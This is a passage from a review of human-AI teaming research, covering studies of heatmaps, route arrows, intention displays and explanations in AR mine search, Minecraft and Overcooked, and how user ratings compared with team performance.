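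In those rounds, the agent didn't move the crosshair, so people had no teammate to avoid. They had to decide whether to follow the agent's plan, which was drawn across a crowded screen. The agent was designed to be wrong 20% of the time.

#### A heatmap for a moving teammate

Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, put a heatmap into a live search. A person wearing an augmented-reality headset looks for hidden mines on a grid with the help of a simulated drone. The heatmap colours each square by the probability that it contains a mine, and the program updates it after each sensor reading. The sensor raises a false alarm over 10% of empty squares and misses 1% of mines. If a square starts at 10%, an alarm raises it to:

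$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 52\%$$

The program can also draw arrows along a recommended route. People finished faster with arrows, with or without the heatmap, than with the heatmap alone. The heatmap was still useful, because people who saw both left the recommended route more often than people who saw only arrows.

In a later summary, *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes report that many participants missed changes to the heatmap that happened outside their field of view, a problem that a still picture doesn't have. They suggested an alert whenever the drone found a likely mine. The arrows sometimes reversed direction abruptly, which people found confusing.

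### What people preferred and how teams performed

Ratings of the agent were a poor guide to team performance in several of these studies. In Minecraft, people rated the agent with the tree display as more intelligent and a better partner than the agent without explanations. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, although the trees made novices no faster and explanations slowed experts down. Status phrases were the only display that helped novices, but they significantly raised only the rating of closeness to the agent.

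Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found a similar mismatch among 60 people who played Overcooked with an agent that followed a planning algorithm. Half of them could see the agent's intentions. This had no significant effect on scores over 50 short games (p = .370), but those who saw the intentions trusted the agent more, believed it contributed more to the team and pressed fewer keys. Teams tended to score higher when the person did more of the work, so leaving more of it to the agent was not an advantage.

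Scores rose when people saw the predicted moves, and people felt better able to anticipate the agent. But they were no more satisfied with it, and they didn't rate the teamwork as significantly more efficient than people without predictions did. With speech, ratings of the bond with the agent fell, while scores stayed close to those for text.

Team scores and questionnaires don't measure how the two players interact. Gyevnar and Towers propose counting how often a person and an agent get in each other's way, which would suit Overcooked well. Fernandes and Sardinha's program already detects when the person is blocking the agent, so researchers could run the same detector silently in the control group and compare the two groups' counts.
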